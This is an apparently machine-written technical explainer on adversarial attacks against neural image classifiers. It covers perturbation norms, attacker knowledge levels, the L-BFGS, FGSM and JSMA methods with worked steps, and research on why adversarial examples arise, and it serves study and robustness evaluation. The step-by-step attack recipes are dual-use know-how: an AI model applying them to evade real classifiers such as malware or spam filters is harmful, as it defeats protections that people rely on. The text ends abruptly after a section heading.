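# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: white-box and black-box methods from JSMA and DeepFool to SimBA and Square Attack

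## Image classifiers, perturbations and what an attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would still give the original one. The input can be a sound recording, a text or a computer program, but much of the research concerns pictures and the neural networks that sort them into classes. For example, a network labels an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon, although people still see a panda. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration.

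Security is the obvious reason to study these procedures, but they can also expose rare failures that random testing misses, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching even one failure. Carlini and colleagues also treat attacks as a measure of how far machine vision is from human vision, since a classifier that beats people on ordinary pictures can do no better than guessing on perturbed ones.

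### An image as a list of numbers

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Scaling them so that black is 0 and white is 1, then writing the rows one after another, turns the image into a vector x of n numbers between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers use both scales, so a change of 8 in one paper is a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, in another.

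Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the literature. MNIST holds handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers (Idiap, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, also in ten classes. It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet holds ordinary photographs, and the usual task on it has 1,000 classes. Its images vary in size, so researchers resize them to suit the network. Inception v3, which appears in many attack papers, takes colour images of 299×299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

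### From the image to a label

A classifier is a function that takes the image vector and returns one number per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits, the class scores that the network computes just before its last step. Logits can be any real numbers. The last step, softmax, turns them into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(Zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Zⱼ) over all classes, so logits of 2, 1 and 0.1 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest value. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but not that predictions with a probability of 0.66 are right 66% of the time.

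The decision boundary between two labels is the set of points where their scores tie for highest. It is impossible to picture in 784 dimensions, so Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, begin with a network that has only two inputs, each between 0 and 1. They trained it to round the inputs and compute their logical AND, so (0.7, 0.3) should give 0 and (0.8, 0.6) should give 1. The output is low in one region of the unit square and high in another, with a divide between them. A small change to one coordinate is enough to move an input near the divide across it.

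An attacker can use gradients to choose how to change an image. Training also uses gradients. It computes how a measure of error would change if each weight of the network changed a little, then adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how an output would change if each pixel changed a little. For a score z = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels x plus a constant b, the gradient is x with respect to the weights and w with respect to the pixels. In a deep network, the gradient with respect to the pixels differs from image to image, but the backward pass used in training can also produce it with little extra computation.

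### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation δ is the altered image minus the original. Attack papers measure it with one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the values that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

Different norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning 32 black pixels of an MNIST digit fully white gives an ℓ0 of 32, an ℓ2 of √32 ≈ 5.7 and an ℓ∞ of 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ0 of 784, an ℓ2 of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 and an ℓ∞ of 0.1. The first perturbation is much smaller in ℓ0 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The number of values in an image also affects ℓ2. Changing every value by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 of 0.28 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on an ImageNet picture at Inception's input size, so ℓ2 figures from different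 datasets are not directly comparable. Definitions of ℓ0 vary for colour images, since Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three channels change, while other authors count each channel.

The norm also affects how much each pixel changes. For the linear score above, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) compares steps of size ε under two norms. The ℓ2 step is ε·w/‖w‖₂, which changes pixels with large weights the most. The ℓ∞ step is ε·sign(w), which changes every pixel with a nonzero weight by ε.

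Researchers measure perturbations with norms because the attacker is supposed to leave the picture looking the same, and nobody has an equation for that. One argument for ℓ∞ comes from hardware. A digital sensor rounds brightness to a fixed number of levels, so it can't record a small enough change to each pixel. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* calls ℓ∞ a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because people also react to how many pixels change.

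These norms can overstate or understate the change a person sees. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a slight rotation or shift of a photograph is nearly invisible but produces a large distance. Removing a few important edges, by contrast, can change what people see while the distance stays small. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. The 32 white pixels in the example above produce a larger distance, 5.7.

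In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether p-norms match human perception. Participants looked at a picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat and increased a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. If a norm matched perception, all the just-noticeable perturbations of one picture would have about the same size in that norm, but they did not. On the macaw, the median participant noticed a perturbation from a gradient attack at an ℓ2 length of about 1,049 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), but noticed a uniform change to every value only at about 4,402. Another comparison is evidence against all p-norms. Two perturbations of the cat each changed 288 red values by an equal amount, so they have the same size in any p-norm. Participants noticed the change at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered over the picture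 and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

The study is small, with only three pictures and 42 participants after inattentive ones were excluded. Participants could also go back to the original for comparison, which a real inspector often cannot do. Still, the cat result does not depend on picking the right norm or threshold. Measures based on neural networks may do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a distance between a trained network's internal responses to two images, correlates well with how easily people notice a perturbation. Sen and colleagues had also tried a network-based distance and rejected it, but they set a stricter test than correlation, requiring a single threshold per picture that separates visible perturbations from invisible ones.

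Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a precise test that a model ought to pass first. A model that withstands small ℓ∞ changes may still fail in other ways, but one that cannot withstand them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument supports using norms to show that a model is weak, but not to show that it is safe.

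### Two ways to pose the problem

With a norm in hand, the attacker's task becomes an optimisation problem, and there are two common versions of it. One asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y,

where y is the correct class and x + δ must remain a valid image with values between 0 and 1. The other fixes a budget ε in advance and asks for the most damage within it:

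maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class, which grows as that probability shrinks.

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within that budget. If the smallest successful perturbation for every image were known, robust accuracy could be found by counting the images that the model classifies correctly without an attack and whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. For deep networks, however, finding the smallest perturbation is a non-linear, non-convex problem that usually can't be solved exactly. An attack may return a larger perturbation than necessary, or fail on an image where a better attack might succeed, so robust accuracy measured by attack is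 only an upper estimate. Proofs that no perturbation within the budget works would give a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner describe that approach as substantially harder in practice.

Papers on attacks tend to report the success rate instead, which is the share of attempted images for which the attack reaches its goal. If a model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack on those 9,500 flips 5,700 within the budget, the success rate is 60 per cent. The model still classifies 3,800 of the 10,000 images correctly, so its robust accuracy is 38 per cent.

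An attack's success rate is misleading when the attempted images include ones the model already misclassified. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers know, cite an attack with a 45.4 per cent success rate on an Inception v3 network. Networks of this type misclassify about 23.8 per cent of the same kind of images without any attack. They propose squaring both rates and subtracting, which gives 0.454² − 0.238², or about 0.15. A simpler remedy is to report accuracy on clean images alongside robust accuracy, at equal budgets, which Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list among established good practice.

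### What the attacker wants

Papernot and colleagues distinguish four goals, in rising order of difficulty:

- Confidence reduction: the probability of the correct class falls, and the label may stay the same.
- Misclassification: the label changes to any wrong class.
- Targeted misclassification: some input, of whatever origin, receives a class that the attacker chose.
- Source/target misclassification: a particular input, say a picture of a 3, receives a chosen class, say 8.

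The last two differ in their starting point. An image of pure noise that a network labels "television" is a targeted misclassification with no source class. Strictly, it is not an adversarial example in the sense used here, because it has no correct class. Most later papers start from a real image and distinguish only between untargeted attacks (any wrong class) and targeted attacks (a chosen class).

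The results of a targeted attack depend heavily on how the target class is chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest one. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

### What the attacker knows

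The same 2015 paper ranks attackers from strongest to weakest by how much they know. It uses this ranking to place its own attack, JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels, at the "architecture" level.

| Level in Papernot and colleagues | What the attacker has | Usual name now |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The network with its weights, the training set and the training method | White-box |
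| Architecture | The layers and all weights, without the training set | White-box |
| Training data | Similar data, from which to train a stand-in network | Transfer attack |
| Oracle | The model's outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice, perhaps a limited number | Black-box with queries |
| Samples | Pairs of inputs and outputs that the attacker did not choose | Black-box without queries |

The label "architecture" is misleading because this level also includes the weights, which an attacker needs to compute an input gradient. An attacker who has the weights gains little from the training set.

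At the oracle level, a service may return scores, such as "cat, 0.66; dog, 0.24", or only the label "cat". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks on the first kind of service score-based and attacks on the second decision-based (also known as label-only). If a score drops from 0.66 to 0.64, the attacker can see that a change helped, but a label alone stays the same until the image crosses the decision boundary. Both kinds of attack are measured by the number of queries they use, where a query is an image submitted to the model. A transfer attack can build the perturbation without querying the target. The attacker uses their own network, with full access to its gradients, and submits only the finished image to the target.

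NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks a test against the worst case. Carlini and colleagues insist on the white-box test for any defence, following the rule in cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Robustness against an attacker with full access implies robustness against one with less, but not the reverse. Even with full access, a gradient attack can make a model look more robust than it is, because the model may give useless gradients (gradient masking) while adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget.

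However, not all attackers can be ranked on a single scale. For example, there is no obvious way to rank an attacker who has the training data but cannot query the model against one who can query it but has no data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence. They rank two pieces of information only when one can be derived from the other. Weights rank above scores, and scores above labels, because an attacker can compute the scores from the weights and read the label from the scores. Knowing a network's design without its weights gives an attacker neither scores nor labels, so it has no fixed place in this ranking.

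They then compared published results for untargeted attacks under this scheme. On undefended ImageNet networks, a label-only attack succeeded on 99.5 per cent of images and a score-based one on 98.5 per cent, about the same as attacks with access to the weights. The best transfer attack reached 93.5 per cent. These figures come from different papers with different norms and budgets, often with one attack per type of access, so small differences between them are not meaningful. It is more believable that, on undefended models, attackers without the weights can succeed nearly as often as those with them if they have something else to compensate. In transfer attacks, this is usually the target's own training data and training procedure, which the attacker uses to train the stand-in. Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that the papers they surveyed assume knowledge of the training procedure without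 saying so.

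## The discovery that imperceptible changes alter a classifier's answer

Spammers were evading email classifiers before anyone tried to fool image classifiers. They disguised words typical of spam or added words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers began to analyse this evasion in 2004, at first for linear filters, which add up a fixed weight for each word. Evading a linear filter is easy for someone who knows the weights, because the most useful word to add is the same for every message.

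Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to non-linear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper whose online version is dated 2017. The target classifier computes a number g(x) and flags x as malicious unless g(x) is negative. The attacker takes small steps against the gradient of g, and pulls the sample back whenever the total change exceeds a limit. These steps can lead to a region with no training data, where the attacker's estimate of g is unreliable, so Biggio and colleagues added an optional "mimicry" term that draws the sample towards known legitimate examples.

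Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on 100 MNIST digits. The classifier mistook an altered 3 for a 7, although without the mimicry term the digit only weakly resembled a 7. The attack was allowed a total change equivalent to turning about 20 black pixels white. A more practical target was detectors of malware in PDF files. These classifiers counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade linear support vector machines. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade until Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term. In an early case of gradient masking, the network's output was nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient alone gave the attack no direction.

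### The L-BFGS attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for changes to images that people would hardly notice. They were testing the common assumption that a network that classifies an image correctly will give the same answer for all very similar images. The PDF attack did not have to be invisible, because people don't look at keyword counts.

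For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they wanted the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network answer l. Since they could not solve this exactly for a deep network, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is small when the network gives class l a high probability. For a given c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from successive gradients and keeps each pixel in its allowed range. They then searched over c.

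A linear classifier shows what c does. Suppose it chooses class l when the score z = w·x + b is positive, the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), the weight vector has length 5 and the image has a score of −1. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 1/5 = 0.2. With c = 1, the optimum has length 0.48, more than twice what is needed. With c = 2.5 it has length 0.2, and with c = 3 only 0.12, which leaves the label unchanged. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still works. (The paper speaks of the minimum c, which would be right if c multiplied the loss instead.)

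Szegedy and colleagues' attack succeeded on every image they tried. They altered photographs of other things until AlexNet, the ImageNet network of 2012, labelled them all "ostrich". The distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters.

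The MNIST experiments show that the direction of a perturbation matters much more than its size. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.6, made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. Random noise at 0.3, five times as strong, caused errors on only 5 per cent.

A softmax classifier with no hidden layers needed an average distortion of 0.062 to change its answers, about the same as the deeper network, so depth was not the cause either. Very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the required distortion to 0.14 but also raised test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

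Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a difference between two inputs. The bounds for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because there may be no perturbation that every layer stretches by its maximum.

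"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability. It compared them to the rational numbers, which are found arbitrarily close to every real number even though a number drawn at random is almost never rational. This would explain why networks do well on test images but fail on images almost identical to them. However, the same altered images often fooled networks trained on different data, which would be surprising if the pockets were peculiar to one network.

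### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the repeated optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss for the correct class with respect to the pixels. Each pixel then moves by ε, the ℓ∞ limit on how much any pixel may change, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. If three pixels are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, their gradients are 0.3, −0.02 and 0.1, and ε is 0.01, the new values are 0.21, 0.49 and 0.91. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.0042. If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the limit would raise it more, since each pixel contributes its gradient times its change.

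In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The pattern of gradient signs used in the step looks like coloured noise on its own, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2 per cent confidence.

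Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets. Their table includes a maxout network, which is a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
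| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Goodfellow and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a visible change. They argue that this is acceptable because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits easily.

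### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of deep networks, and they developed FGSM from that explanation. Many researchers had previously blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that popular networks are deliberately designed to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

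A simple linear score shows how imperceptible changes could be enough to alter a classifier's answer. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the score gives each value a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, and an attacker changes each value by 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.0015. The aligned changes therefore have about 388 times the typical effect of the random ones, although both perturbations have the same size in every norm. This ratio is √150,528, so it grows with the number of pixels.

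Several experiments fit this account. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This continuous range of adversarial examples contradicts the idea that they lie in scattered pockets. Training on FGSM images reduced the maxout network's error on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86 and 91 per cent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

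However, the calculation does not explain why a shift of 0.59 should change the label. If images of two classes differed by 0.1 per value in the direction of the weights' signs, their scores would differ by about 15 and 0.59 would hardly matter, because high dimension magnifies the difference between classes as well as the attack. A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable only if its weights align poorly with the differences between the classes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* starts from this gap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) summarises that paper's explanation as a decision boundary that tilts and passes close to the data along directions in which ordinary images vary little.

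Direct measurements also provide evidence against linearity in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line between two images. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, although they should lie on the same one if the linear account were right. The FGSM direction also crossed significantly more non-linearity than a random direction did. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites FGSM error rates on ImageNet of about 63 to 69 per cent for ε anywhere from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, whereas a step 16 times as long should do far more damage if the loss kept rising linearly.

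A weaker claim still holds. The gradient gives a direction in which many tiny changes reinforce one another, even if the network is not linear all the way to the altered image.

### Is high dimension enough by itself?

Some theorists argue that no classifier could avoid the problem, because in high dimensions almost every point is a short step from a different label. A simple example is a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, where the first coordinate of a random point typically has a size of only 1/√784, or about 0.036. If a classifier cuts the sphere in half where that coordinate is zero, about 95 per cent of all points lie within roughly 0.07 of the cut. With any other division into two equal parts, at least as many points lie that close to the other class.

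Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, place work by Fawzi and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues in this family. The proofs assume certain data distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs may not resemble. Ilyas and colleagues object that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 70.9 per cent accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell to zero. Geometry may well limit robustness, but it cannot explain why one network is more robust than another on the same images.

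### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the data. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. An artificial example is a faint pattern, too weak to see, that appears in every picture of one class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the pattern because the loss doesn't depend on whether a person could see it.

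Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set in which every label looks wrong. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until a trained network assigned it another class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed slightly towards "cat" was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

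The second network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy when the new classes were random, against 95.3 per cent for normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. It had therefore learned something useful about real cats, which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network. In a stricter version, each class always moved to the next one in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9 per cent with random classes and 64.4 per cent in the stricter version.

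In a second experiment, they paired each training image with an unrelated one and adjusted the unrelated image's pixels until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The adjusted images contain mainly the features that this network uses. A network given ordinary training on them classified 85.4 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 48.2 per cent under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25 and 4.49 per cent. Because the training method was the same, the data must account for at least part of the vulnerability.

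The online journal Distill published several replies, three of which test the relabelling experiment. Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) suspected that the perturbations also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear model restricted to ten robust features and trained on the random version reached 23.5 per cent on real test images, so leakage could explain a good part of the 63.3 per cent. On the stricter version, the same kind of model reached 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The stricter version's 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence, though lower.

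*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, used it to label the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the real test set. Another network, trained on clothing pictures that an MNIST network had labelled as digits, classified 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that wrong labels from a trained network carry information about that network, so training on them is a form of distillation. On this view, the relabelling experiment shows that one network can learn from another's errors. Ilyas and his co-authors reply that the features passed between the networks must work on real images, otherwise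 the second network would fail too.

Nakkiran's (2019) reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, limits both interpretations. He built perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting points, still classify the image correctly. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they fooled the original network 98.6 per cent of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8 per cent. He then repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with these perturbations. The new network reached 2.5 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled images, compared with 23.7 per cent for standard perturbations at the same budget. These adversarial examples contain nothing that helps a network classify real images. The result also counts against a simple distillation account, because the labels match the first network's predictions with both kinds of perturbation.

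Nakkiran also produced the same weakness in a network trained on data with no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting was the cause here.

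In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from such "bugs", and say they never meant to deny it. They argue that repairing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that do predict the label. The experiments support this modest claim well, but they do not establish what share of adversarial examples has each cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two kinds as distinct and holds that researchers should separate them.

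### Features that share the same space

One possible explanation for this sensitivity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an ImageNet network that computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers. At most 512 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so some of the 1,000 class directions must overlap, and activity along one affects the scores for others.

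Few features are active in an ordinary image, so the leakage stays small. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 others. If two of them are active at strength 1, they add 0.1 to its value. An attacker who activates all 40 at the same strength adds 2, which could easily exceed the feature's normal value. As in the linear argument, many small effects add up, but here they do so across internal features as well as pixels. This may also explain why a perturbation looks like noise, since the 40 features don't need to share anything a person would recognise.

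*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests the link between superposition and adversarial examples in toy models and in ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause. That conclusion is narrower than the title and compatible with the results on non-robust features, because a network could use a fragile but predictive pattern and also suffer from interference between features.

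*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes a different cause, the very high dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to one concept. It also cites an earlier finding that adversarial examples exist even on the data manifold, the thin region where natural images are found. This finding is evidence against the popular view that networks fail only when an attack pushes an image off the manifold. None of these proposals has yet replaced the others.

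### Do the perturbations affect people?

The word "imperceptible" describes the ImageNet examples much better than the MNIST ones. A perturbation that people don't notice might still influence them slightly, and experiments have tested this in two ways.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which participants saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a machine had given. They chose correctly well above chance for most of the images. People can therefore anticipate some of the machine's errors, but the participants were predicting its labels rather than reporting what they saw themselves.

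The other way is to measure people's judgements. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed participants altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. Perturbations designed to fool many networks at once also influenced the participants' choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found a bias even without a time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Their participants compared two altered versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Their choices leaned towards the version perturbed towards that class.

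A forced choice can reveal a very weak preference, and someone who finds one picture of a vase slightly more cat-like than another still sees a vase. The same perturbation can make a network label the vase "cat" with high confidence, so a gap between people and networks remains. But these results weaken the claim that people are completely insensitive to the patterns networks use, and they fit the view that at least some of those patterns are real properties of images.

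## JSMA: changing a few influential pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a targeted white-box attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount. On handwritten digits, JSMA usually turns black pixels white. It tries to keep the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation small, and researchers call attacks with this aim sparse. Papernot and colleagues expected sparse changes to be useful beyond images, for example on malware, since a program is harder to alter than a picture.

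### A slope in two dimensions

In the toy network that rounds two inputs and computes their logical AND, a small change to one input can make the output wrong. The output is 0.11 for the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43). Both 0.37 and 0.43 round to 0, so the correct answer is 0 for both, but the second output rounds to 1. Increasing the second input by 0.06 raises the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14.

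Anyone who has the weights can compute this slope at any point. It is large around (1, 0.4) and almost zero wherever either input is close to 0, so (1, 0.37) is a much better starting point for an attack than (1, 0). The attacker can also compare the slopes with respect to the two inputs to decide which one to change.

### From the Jacobian to a pair of pixels

The Jacobian of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs is a matrix of 7,840 partial derivatives. Each entry ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score of class j changes as pixel i gets brighter. FGSM needs only the gradient of a single number, the loss. The Jacobian contains a separate gradient for each class, so an attacker can look for pixels to change that will raise the target class's score and lower the others.

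The saliency map condenses the Jacobian into one number per pixel. For a target class t, aᵢ is the slope of the target's score with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ is the sum of the slopes of all the other classes' scores. The pixel's saliency is aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ is not negative and bᵢ is not positive, and 0 otherwise. Brightening a pixel with high saliency raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes.

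Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels in their experiments. In their example, one pixel has a target slope of 5, but its other-class slopes add up to 0.1, which violates the condition on the other classes. A second pixel's other-class slopes add up to −6, but its target slope is −0.5, which violates the condition on the target. Together they have a target slope of 4.5 and an other-class slope of −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Pixels in larger groups could offset one another in the same way, but the number of combinations would grow quickly.

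The whole attack is a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that is still available and take the pair with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both pixels. With θ = +1, both become fully white.
4. Remove pixels that have reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the network now gives the target class, if the number of steps has reached its limit, or if no pixels are left. Otherwise start again.

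The attacker limits the percentage of pixels that can be changed. For a 784-pixel image, a limit of 14.5 per cent allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels in total. Papernot and colleagues chose θ = +1 because the attack had to change more pixels when θ was smaller.

JSMA computes the slopes from the layer before the softmax, because softmax produces extreme slopes that carry little information about how the network responds to its input. Using the softmax probabilities would also make the condition on the other classes redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose, and bᵢ would always equal −aᵢ. The saliency would then be just aᵢ².

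Logits also have a drawback, which Carlini and Wagner describe. The saliency map gives full weight to a rise in a class's logit from −100 to −90, although the class has practically no probability at either value. If brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the pixel fails the test even though brightening it would help the attack.

### The MNIST experiment

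Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional design for reading digits. The network had 99.41 per cent accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in total. When the attack could change at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels, 97.10 per cent of attempts succeeded. Successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. Raising the limit further hardly improved the success rate.

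Darkening pixels rather than brightening them succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that erasing ink removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. But the test conditions may explain much of the gap. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, set no limit on the number of steps and counted only the easiest target for each image. On one of their MNIST networks, attacks using slopes of the probabilities succeeded every time, changing 16.9 pixels on average when darkening and 17.9 when brightening.

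In another test, Papernot and colleagues started from an all-black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels that JSMA whitened formed a recognisable digit. The saliency map evidently reflected something of the digits' real shapes. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attacks, which need smaller changes, none of the results was recognisable.

### Which digits are hard to change

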